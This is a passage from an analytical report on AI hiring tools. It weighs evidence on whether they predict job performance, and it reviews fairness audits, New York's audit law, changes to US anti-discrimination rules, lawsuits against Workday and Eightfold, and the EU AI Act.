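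Cowgill argues that the model improved on the recruiters whose past decisions it was trained on, rather than just copying their prejudices, because those recruiters were inconsistent. They usually rejected candidates with unusual backgrounds but occasionally let one through, perhaps because a recruiter was in a good mood or a different recruiter made the decision, and the model learned from how those few did. If the recruiters had rejected every candidate of this kind, the model would have had no data on how such candidates did.

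Li and colleagues built an exploring model that deliberately favours candidates whose prospects are uncertain, rather than relying on this luck. Its estimated hiring rate was slightly below the conventional model's and far above the recruiters'. However, these estimates come from a simulation on past applications, and no employer used either model.

The researchers compared the models with recruiters more directly by looking at people the company had interviewed. Each model, including the one that imitates the recruiters' choices, selected the half of the interviewees it scored highest. The researchers then looked at the cases where two models disagreed.

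| Models compared | Hired, among the first model's picks only | Hired, among the second model's picks only |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional and imitation recruiter | 16.7% | 7.5% |
| Exploring and imitation recruiter | 16.6% | 6.3% |
| Exploring and conventional | 10.7% | 8.2% |

Both models clearly beat the imitation recruiter, but the difference between them is too small to mean much.

When the researchers made the conventional model select interviewees in proportion to each ethnic group's share of applicants, its estimated hiring rate fell from 32% to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. The exploring model selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than this quota required without a similar drop in its hiring rate, probably because it could select several strong candidates in one month and none in the next.

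All these figures concern who got hired. The company had performance ratings for only 180 of the hires in this analysis and promotion records for 233. Hires the imitation recruiter favoured were less likely to get a top rating. Those the exploring model favoured were more likely to be promoted but not noticeably more likely to get a top rating, and the conventional model's scores had no clear relation to either. Li and colleagues warn that such a small group may be unrepresentative. They found no sign that recruiters were passing over easy hires to find better workers, but their data don't establish that the models would have done so.

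The simulation also limited the exploring model to learning from applicants the company had actually interviewed. If the model selected 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed only five of them, it could learn only from those five. In a live trial it would learn from all 50, and its estimate for theatre graduates would become more certain sooner. If the five were unusually good, the simulation would also overrate theatre graduates, although the researchers found no sign that recruiters were picking out hidden talent.

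### Commercial software against professional raters

The 2026 experiment by Avery and colleagues tested a commercial hiring tool. The team advertised three real technology jobs in the United States in 2024, and 1,019 applicants completed a recorded interview. The tool scored the interview transcripts, and four professional recruiters scored the same interviews from the video or audio on the same scale. A separate commercial tool scored the applicants' résumés against the job description.

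The interview tool, as described, closely resembles HireVue's software. It analyses transcripts with the language model RoBERTa and was built using interviews that two or three trained people had rated. If the tool is HireVue's, the study is an unusually independent check of it, because the Australian Research Council funded the work and the researchers registered their plans in advance.

A year later, the team found about 80% of these applicants on LinkedIn. The table shows how much the chance of each outcome rose when a score was one standard deviation higher.

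| Outcome on LinkedIn | Interview software | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 7.2 points | 3.9 points |
| In work, among those unemployed when they applied | 7.9 points | 1.2 points |
| Senior job title | 6.1 points | −1.2 points |

About 44% of the applicants had a new job or role. The software's interview scores correlated only weakly with this outcome, at about 0.14, and the human raters' scores did too, at about 0.08. An applicant whose software score was one standard deviation above average had roughly a 51% chance of having a new job or role. The human ratings added almost nothing to the prediction once the software's score was included.

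Avery and colleagues' claim that the software was substantially better than the recruiters is less certain than it sounds. For the two outcomes the team had registered, the gap between software and recruiters falls just short of statistical significance. The gap is clear only for seniority, which the team added later. A senior title is also a poor test of prediction, because many of these people may already have been senior when they applied.

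The software's lead may have another cause. More than 60% of the hundred largest US companies use the interview platform, so some applicants may later have applied to employers that screened them with the same software. Since people who score well once tend to score well again, the software would then be predicting its own later decisions. This would not affect the human raters' scores in the same way, but the study can't show how often it happened.

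The résumé tool predicted whether applicants would get a new job about as well as the human raters did. Among 2,437 applicants, a score one standard deviation higher went with a 4.3-point higher chance of getting one. The score was unrelated to seniority, which is odd because the tool reads work histories.

The human raters' score for the first answer correlated at more than 0.80 with their score for each later answer, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the software, so they may have made up their minds early. Their scores also became less predictive as the day went on. But each rater had to score about 250 interviews in 15 days, and an employer's own managers might do better with ten candidates for a job in their team. Disagreement between raters explains little of the gap in predictive accuracy. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.66, so removing all of that noise would raise their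 correlation with getting a new job only from about 0.08 to 0.10.

### Conducting an interview and scoring it

Before scoring anyone, Avery and colleagues randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants to different next steps. Some only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested. Others had to book a live video interview or record their answers alone.

| Next step | Applicants | Completed it |
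|---|---|---|
| Click a link | 667 | 85% |
| Live video interview with a person | 94 | 68% |
| Recorded interview | 2,535 | 40% |

Recorded interviews also drove away many good applicants. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 41% completed the recorded interview and 77% completed the live one, although the live group was small. Women were as likely as men to click the link, but 5 percentage points less likely to complete a recorded interview.

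Most of the applicants who dropped out did so because they had to record an interview at all. The researchers told some applicants that AI would assess their recording and others that people would. Completion was only 3 percentage points lower among those told AI would assess them, a difference that could be due to chance. An employer could therefore drop the scoring software, keep the recorded interview, and still lose most of these applicants.

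Losing applicants who don't complete the assessment can cancel much of a tool's benefit. In the earlier example, an employer that hires the top 100 of 500 applicants with a coefficient of 0.24 gets about 63 successes. If only 200 of the 500 complete the interview, the employer has to hire half of them and gets about 58 successes, even if the people who drop out are no better than the rest. A vendor's validity study would not measure this loss, because it includes only people who took the assessment.

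Two experiments from 2025 used software that interviews applicants in a live conversation. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel compared applicants interviewed by a voice AI with applicants interviewed by a person. Ada Aka and colleagues compared applicants interviewed by an AI with applicants who had no interview. Both teams looked at how people judged these applicants later in the recruitment process, as Avery and colleagues explain.

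If a voice AI did well in the first comparison, that would mean it is a capable interviewer. It might ask every question properly or put applicants at ease, and so give recruiters better material to judge. The result wouldn't show whether software can do the judging, so a vendor that sells automatic scores can't cite it as evidence for them, even if its product also talks to applicants. In the second comparison, any benefit might come simply from having an extra interview. Testing whether the AI mattered would require another group interviewed by people.

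### Once applicants know about the tool

A score that predicts well while applicants are unaware of it may stop working once they learn what it rewards. Cowgill's experiment can't test this, because the applicants didn't know that an algorithm was reading their résumés. If they had learned that certain verbs helped, everyone would soon have used them, and the company could no longer have used those verbs to distinguish between applicants.

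The job test at the 15 companies offers some indirect evidence on whether applicants learn to fake their answers. Applicants knew they were taking the test, and the same vendor used it for years. If they had learned to fake their answers, the test's effect on how long hires stayed should have faded. Instead, the effect appeared to grow, though only a few branches had used the test for as long as ten quarters. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that managers were learning to use the ratings, and this could have hidden some loss of accuracy.

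The interviews in the 2026 experiment began in April 2024, when anyone could ask a chatbot for a model answer, and applicants had a minute to practise each question before recording. Some may well have had help, but the software's scores were still modestly related to what happened to the applicants afterwards. This is mildly reassuring about text-based scoring, although the experiment did not compare applicants who used a chatbot with those who didn't, and chatbot use may have changed since.

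A screening tool can also affect whether applicants take part. Avery and colleagues asked 606 people with suitable skills to imagine being invited to a recorded or live interview. Those who imagined a recorded interview guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for a live one, and they thought the process was less fair. People who thought the employer had invited more applicants, or that the process was less fair, were less likely to say they would complete the interview. An employer that invites a smaller share of applicants, and tells them so, might therefore have fewer drop out.

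In two earlier field experiments on technology recruitment, Avery and two of the same colleagues found that using AI narrowed the gap between men and women in completing applications, apparently because women expected less bias from it. Showing the AI's scores to human evaluators also closed a gender gap in their assessments, but that change doesn't show which applicants would have done the job better.

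### One employer's model and a vendor's product

Cowgill's experiment is strong evidence that an algorithm can improve hiring decisions. The algorithm found candidates whom experienced recruiters had rejected and whom interviewers then wanted to hire. The job test at the 15 companies was a commercial product, and it reduced turnover.

Neither result shows that a different product works. The company in Cowgill's experiment had several hundred thousand of its own past applications, all for the same job, and it used the model only for that job. A vendor's client may have data on only 50 employees, or on none. Even the successful models from the hiring platform in Mexico did no better than chance at the platform's other employers. A vendor that cites Cowgill's results would need to explain why its own model, built from other data for other jobs, should produce similar results.

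The size of the benefit also depends on what the software replaces. At the company Li and colleagues studied, the recruiters' preferences had almost no relation to whom the company hired after an interview, so even a mediocre model could beat them. Li and colleagues also cite a study of 31-second résumé reviews, which suggests that some recruiters are easy to outperform. An employer that already runs careful structured interviews has less to gain and could lose by switching.

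The published studies may also overstate how well the tools work. Companies that let researchers study their hiring probably take more care over it than most, and a vendor has little reason to share its data if it suspects that its product doesn't work.

Most employers never collect the data that would show whether these tools predict job performance. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff used a commercial search platform to draw up shortlists for employers. The records cover about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies over five years, but the agency kept no record of whom the platform's searches left out and did not systematically track what happened after it sent a shortlist. The pymetrics records also contain no job outcomes.

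A large employer could test its screening software by copying Cowgill's design. It would interview a random half of the applicants the software recommends, regardless of what its recruiters think, and let the recruiters decide on the rest without seeing the scores. Cowgill's version took about 120 extra interviews. To learn about the software's mistakes as well, the employer would have to interview some applicants the software rejects and keep records long enough to see how everyone it hired performed.

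## Audits, regulation and lawsuits

Public scrutiny of hiring tools has produced plenty of evidence about whether they recommend different racial groups, or men and women, at similar rates, but very little about whether the people they recommend do the job well. Much of this imbalance is due to US law.

### Why employers validate only some tests

The legal link between hiring requirements and job performance goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that the requirements violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination. An employer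 could defend such a requirement by showing that it was related to job performance.

Four federal agencies turned this principle into rules in the Uniform Guidelines of 1978. Under the guidelines, an employer that uses a selection procedure with adverse impact is discriminating unless it has validated the procedure. To judge adverse impact, agencies use the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. They generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

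Suppose a tool recommends 50% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 0.76, so the employer needs a validity study. If the vendor adjusts the model until it recommends 45% of Black applicants, the ratio rises to 0.90 and the employer no longer needs the study, whether or not the scores predict job performance. An employer that selected applicants by coin toss would get a ratio of about 1 and wouldn't need a study either.

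Congress wrote Title VII to stop discrimination, so an applicant rejected because of a score that doesn't predict job performance has no claim under the law's disparate-impact rule unless the score also puts a protected group they belong to at a disadvantage.

Even when someone does sue, validity comes up late. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, describes the order of proof:

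1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

If a case settles or fails at the first step, the court never considers the evidence about job performance. Group comparisons are also more convenient, because an auditor can calculate selection rates as soon as a tool has scored some people of known race and sex, whereas a predictive study takes months or years.

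### Three audits from 2020

HireVue and pymetrics both let outsiders examine their products in 2020. O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the author Cathy O'Neil, did an audit for HireVue and reported on it in *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020). Landers, an industrial psychologist, reviewed HireVue's interviews and games. Wilson and colleagues, a team of computer scientists, inspected the code pymetrics used to build its models.

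| | ORCAA | Landers | Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | HireVue's pre-built assessments for early-career jobs | HireVue's standard interviews and games | Pymetrics's games |
| Relationship with the vendor | Consultancy working for HireVue | Audit through Landers's own consulting firm | Pymetrics paid through a university grant |
| Main method | Interviews with interested parties, review of documents | 18 hours of meetings and reading | Inspecting the code and trying to defeat its fairness checks |
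| Evidence on job performance | None | HireVue's summaries of its own studies | None |
| Left out | Custom assessments | Tests of technical skills and job knowledge | Whether the games predict performance |

ORCAA's exclusion of custom assessments matters because they were the products most directly presented as predictors of job performance. A client could have one built around its own sales figures or performance reviews. The pre-built assessments scored eight general competencies, such as adaptability. ORCAA checked whether the software gave candidates the same scores that trained reviewers or established psychological tests would have given them. It concluded that the software did, but published no correlation. Like HireVue's later figures on agreement with human raters, this is evidence of convergent validity.

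ORCAA found that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". That finding does not cover whether they predict job performance.

The audit found that minority candidates' answers were more often sent to a person for scoring. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of recorded answers for human scoring because they contained too little material, and minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue closed the gap by letting the software score short answers too, after confirming that the training data contained enough of them. This made the process fairer and more uniform, but nobody showed that such short answers can predict job performance.

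Landers examined validity much more closely, concluded that HireVue generally met or exceeded industry standards, and found no weakness that critically undermined its approach. Landers most strongly praised HireVue's job analysis, in which the company surveys or interviews employees and managers to decide which competencies a job requires, and thought it more extensive than that of most comparable companies.

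The evidence on job performance was weaker. HireVue reported an average uncorrected correlation of 0.47 across 20 studies with 83,569 people, about twice the 0.24 in its later peer-reviewed paper. The documents gave only general labels for the outcomes, such as "job performance" or "turnover", so Landers could not tell exactly what the studies measured. The average also gave more weight to larger studies. If the 20 include the 53,194-person flight attendant study from HireVue's 2021 white paper, well over half the people in the average could come from a study that did not measure anyone's work.

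Landers also noticed that HireVue's documents didn't always distinguish the people used to build a scoring method from the people used to test it. Many of the reported "concurrent validity" figures for the games seemed to come from the same people HireVue had used to develop the scoring, which makes overfitting a serious concern. Some individual games had other gaps:

- HireVue had no reliability figures for its emotional intelligence games, and had not compared the one that was supposed to measure impulse control with any existing measure of impulse control.
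- Scores for emotional stability in the personality game correlated more strongly with an established test of extraversion than with one of emotional stability.

The audit included a comparison of sales at a cosmetics retailer before and after it adopted HireVue. Average sales per transaction were 0.18 standard deviations higher among 1,084 people in 2019 than among 470 people in 2017. Landers pointed out that the economy had also strengthened over that period.

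None of these reservations appeared in HireVue's press release, which quoted the favourable verdict and gave the need to blend interviews with chatbots as an example of an area for improvement (HireVue, 2021). HireVue did publish the audit, so readers could find the criticisms themselves. The company has also supported a research fellowship for Landers, which is a reason to read the general verdict with some caution, but the criticisms are more believable coming from someone friendly to the company.

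The pymetrics audit had unusually strong protections against influence by the company. Pymetrics paid the university before seeing the results, and it could not stop the auditors, Wilson and colleagues, from publishing anything except trade secrets. But it had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors discussed it publicly. They also published their contract and budget.

The auditors found that the code checked each model against the four-fifths rule for two sexes and five racial or ethnic categories, as pymetrics had said. When they fed it deliberately biased data to try to get an unfair model approved, the code either failed to produce a model or corrected the bias each time. The auditors had agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule, and they didn't check combinations such as Black women. So the audit gives good evidence that pymetrics ran the fairness check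 it advertised. But that check used people who had played the games in the past, who may differ from the people who later apply for a particular job.

### Four million applications to pymetrics clients

Bommasani and colleagues studied those later applicants, using records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions. When they pooled the applications, they found no adverse impact. Pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so every other group's rate was at least 90% of the white rate. They then examined each position separately, because US guidance applies to individual jobs, and got different results.

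| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all applications pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Additional recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The researchers analyzed fewer than 1,746 positions because they included only those where enough applicants had reported their race, and about 60% of applicants had not. A position counted as adverse if its impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for testing hundreds of positions at once. Without that correction, 136 positions, or 17.6%, would count as adverse for Black applicants.

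Pooling can hide such gaps because they cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose each job has 100 Black and 100 white applicants:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
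|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Finance | 35 | 55 | 0.64 |
| Both | 105 | 105 | 1.00 |

Bommasani and colleagues did not measure validity, so their results can't show whether the people pymetrics rejected would have done the work badly. Under the guidelines, employers would be expected to have validated the tool for the US jobs among those 82 positions, but the public cannot know whether any of them could have done so.

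The researchers also studied people who applied for several jobs through one vendor. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got "do not recommend" every time, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. On average, pymetrics rejected 41.8% of applications. If each decision were an independent draw at that rate, about 3% of people would be rejected four times in a row (0.418⁴) and about one in 6,000 would be rejected ten times in a row. The researchers used a more careful benchmark based on each position's own rejection rate, and repeated rejection was still more common than it predicts.

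Whether this is unfair depends on how well the games predict job performance, which nobody measured. If they capture abilities that most jobs need, a weak applicant should do badly with many employers. But pymetrics reused the same gameplay for up to 330 days, so if the games mostly capture noise, one bad session can also hurt an applicant's later applications.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. They found that rejections were close to what independent decisions would produce, and take this as a sign that the clustering may come from having one vendor assess everyone. But the earlier researchers had designed their applications to be about equally attractive. Even excellent recruiters would produce little clustering among equally good applicants, so the comparison can't separate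 the effect of a shared vendor from real differences in ability.

They also ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to jobs linked to their own through shared applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

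### New York City's required audits

New York City was one of the first places to require audits by law. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and a summary of the audit is public. The audit must give selection rates and impact ratios by race and sex. For tools that produce scores, auditors report the share of each group that scored above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio and requires no statistics on job performance.

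*Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, is the fullest study of these audits. The researchers spent hundreds of hours searching company websites and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, from only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The other companies weren't necessarily breaking the law, since employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether it covers their software. At the time of the study, the researchers knew of no enforcement action by the city.

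In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Those low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. Many of the other ratios are uncertain because 83% of the audits were missing some applicants' race or sex.

Applicants whose race is unknown can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 90 of 200 applicants known to be Black, or 45%, and 50% of white applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 0.90. Suppose also that the audit left out 100 applicants of unknown race, all of whom were Black. If the tool rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 90 out of 300, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

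Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to audits that disclosed how many people had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the people with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these people had the same racial and sex mix as the rest, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8.

Some audits had little connection with the employer that posted them. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools, and these audits seemed to include results from the same analyses. Auditors can also use "test data" when there isn't enough real data, as they did in 16% of the reports. In at least one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results couldn't show how the tool treats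 real people.

Measuring scores at the median can also mislead. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped score distributions with averages 0.2 standard deviations apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other will score above the overall median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, the ratio is 0.70. A tool can therefore look acceptable in the audit and still have adverse impact at the cut-off the employer uses.

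The researchers' recommendations include a public archive of audits that records the version number of each tool. This would also help researchers who study the tools' validity, since a study of one version may not apply to the next.

### The planned end of the Uniform Guidelines

Since 2026 the federal government has been abandoning the one general rule that pushed US employers to validate their tests. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines were unconstitutional. It argued that liability based on disparities alone pressures employers to make decisions by race. One of its examples was a fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, that had to decide whether to use the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better or discard them because of the disparity.

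The opinion would make tests much easier to defend. According to the Office, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related. The Office also called the existing rules on validation studies unlawful. Under this reading, an employer could defend a screening tool by plausibly explaining why it is relevant to the job, without comparing its scores with job performance.

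The opinion reflects the federal government's position and does not change the statute. The employment lawyer Christopher Patrick said in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that private plaintiffs can still bring adverse-impact claims. The new position mainly affects suits by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which now face a higher bar, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*.

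Other agencies have begun to act on the opinion. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its regulations in July. Law360 reported in October that the EEOC had sent its proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. In its published agenda, the EEOC projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, but the National Law Review reported that no final rule had yet appeared. The EEOC has said that its rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret the guidelines.

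Rescission would remove a legal reason for employers to commission validity studies, so they might commission fewer. It would also make it harder for vendors to sell equal selection rates as legal protection, so they might have to compete more on accuracy. The first effect seems more likely, because most buyers don't ask for validity evidence now, and the risk of a private lawsuit may be too remote to change that.

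### Workday and Eightfold in court

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents they would not otherwise publish, but the two best-known cases about hiring software concern discrimination and applicants' rights to information. Neither case directly requires a court to decide how well the software's scores predict job performance.

In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, one of the largest suppliers of recruiting software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he alleges that employers using the company's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs and that its screening discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let part of the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. The ruling meant that applicants might be able to sue vendors directly.

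In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling found that the software discriminates. In the first, the judge assumed Mobley's allegations were true to decide whether they could support a claim. In the second, the judge considered whether other applicants were in a similar enough position to join. The judge later ordered Workday to identify customers that had switched on certain AI features. This information helps establish who might join the case, but not whether the scores are accurate.

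None of those rulings required Workday to disclose validation data. A trial on the age claim may also produce limited evidence of validity, because federal age-discrimination law lets a defendant rely on a "reasonable factor other than age", which is easier to prove than business necessity. A validity study would help Workday's defence, but a court might not require one.

Job applicants filed *Kistler v. Eightfold* in California in January 2026. They allege that Eightfold compiles information about candidates and scores how well they match a job, and that this makes its output a consumer report, like a credit report. If so, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would entitle them to see the report and dispute mistakes in it. Eightfold disputes the allegations.

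If the applicants win, they could find errors in their reports, such as a missing qualification or another person's work history. Rhea and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested Humantic AI, which sometimes linked one person to another's profile. But confirming that the facts in a report were right would not tell an applicant whether the score predicted anything. No validity study appears to have become public through either lawsuit.

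### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating accuracy than the US guidelines do, because its accuracy requirements apply whether or not a tool has adverse impact. Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates counts as high-risk under the Act, and Bommasani and colleagues think the pymetrics models would probably qualify. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions they give customers.

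These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so vendors may not yet owe employers these figures.

The Act doesn't set a minimum validity coefficient or require vendors to predict job performance. A vendor might therefore try to comply by reporting how closely its software agrees with human raters, or how well it separates a client's employees from outsiders. This approach would depend on regulators accepting such figures as measures of accuracy, even though employers buy the software to find people who will do the job well.
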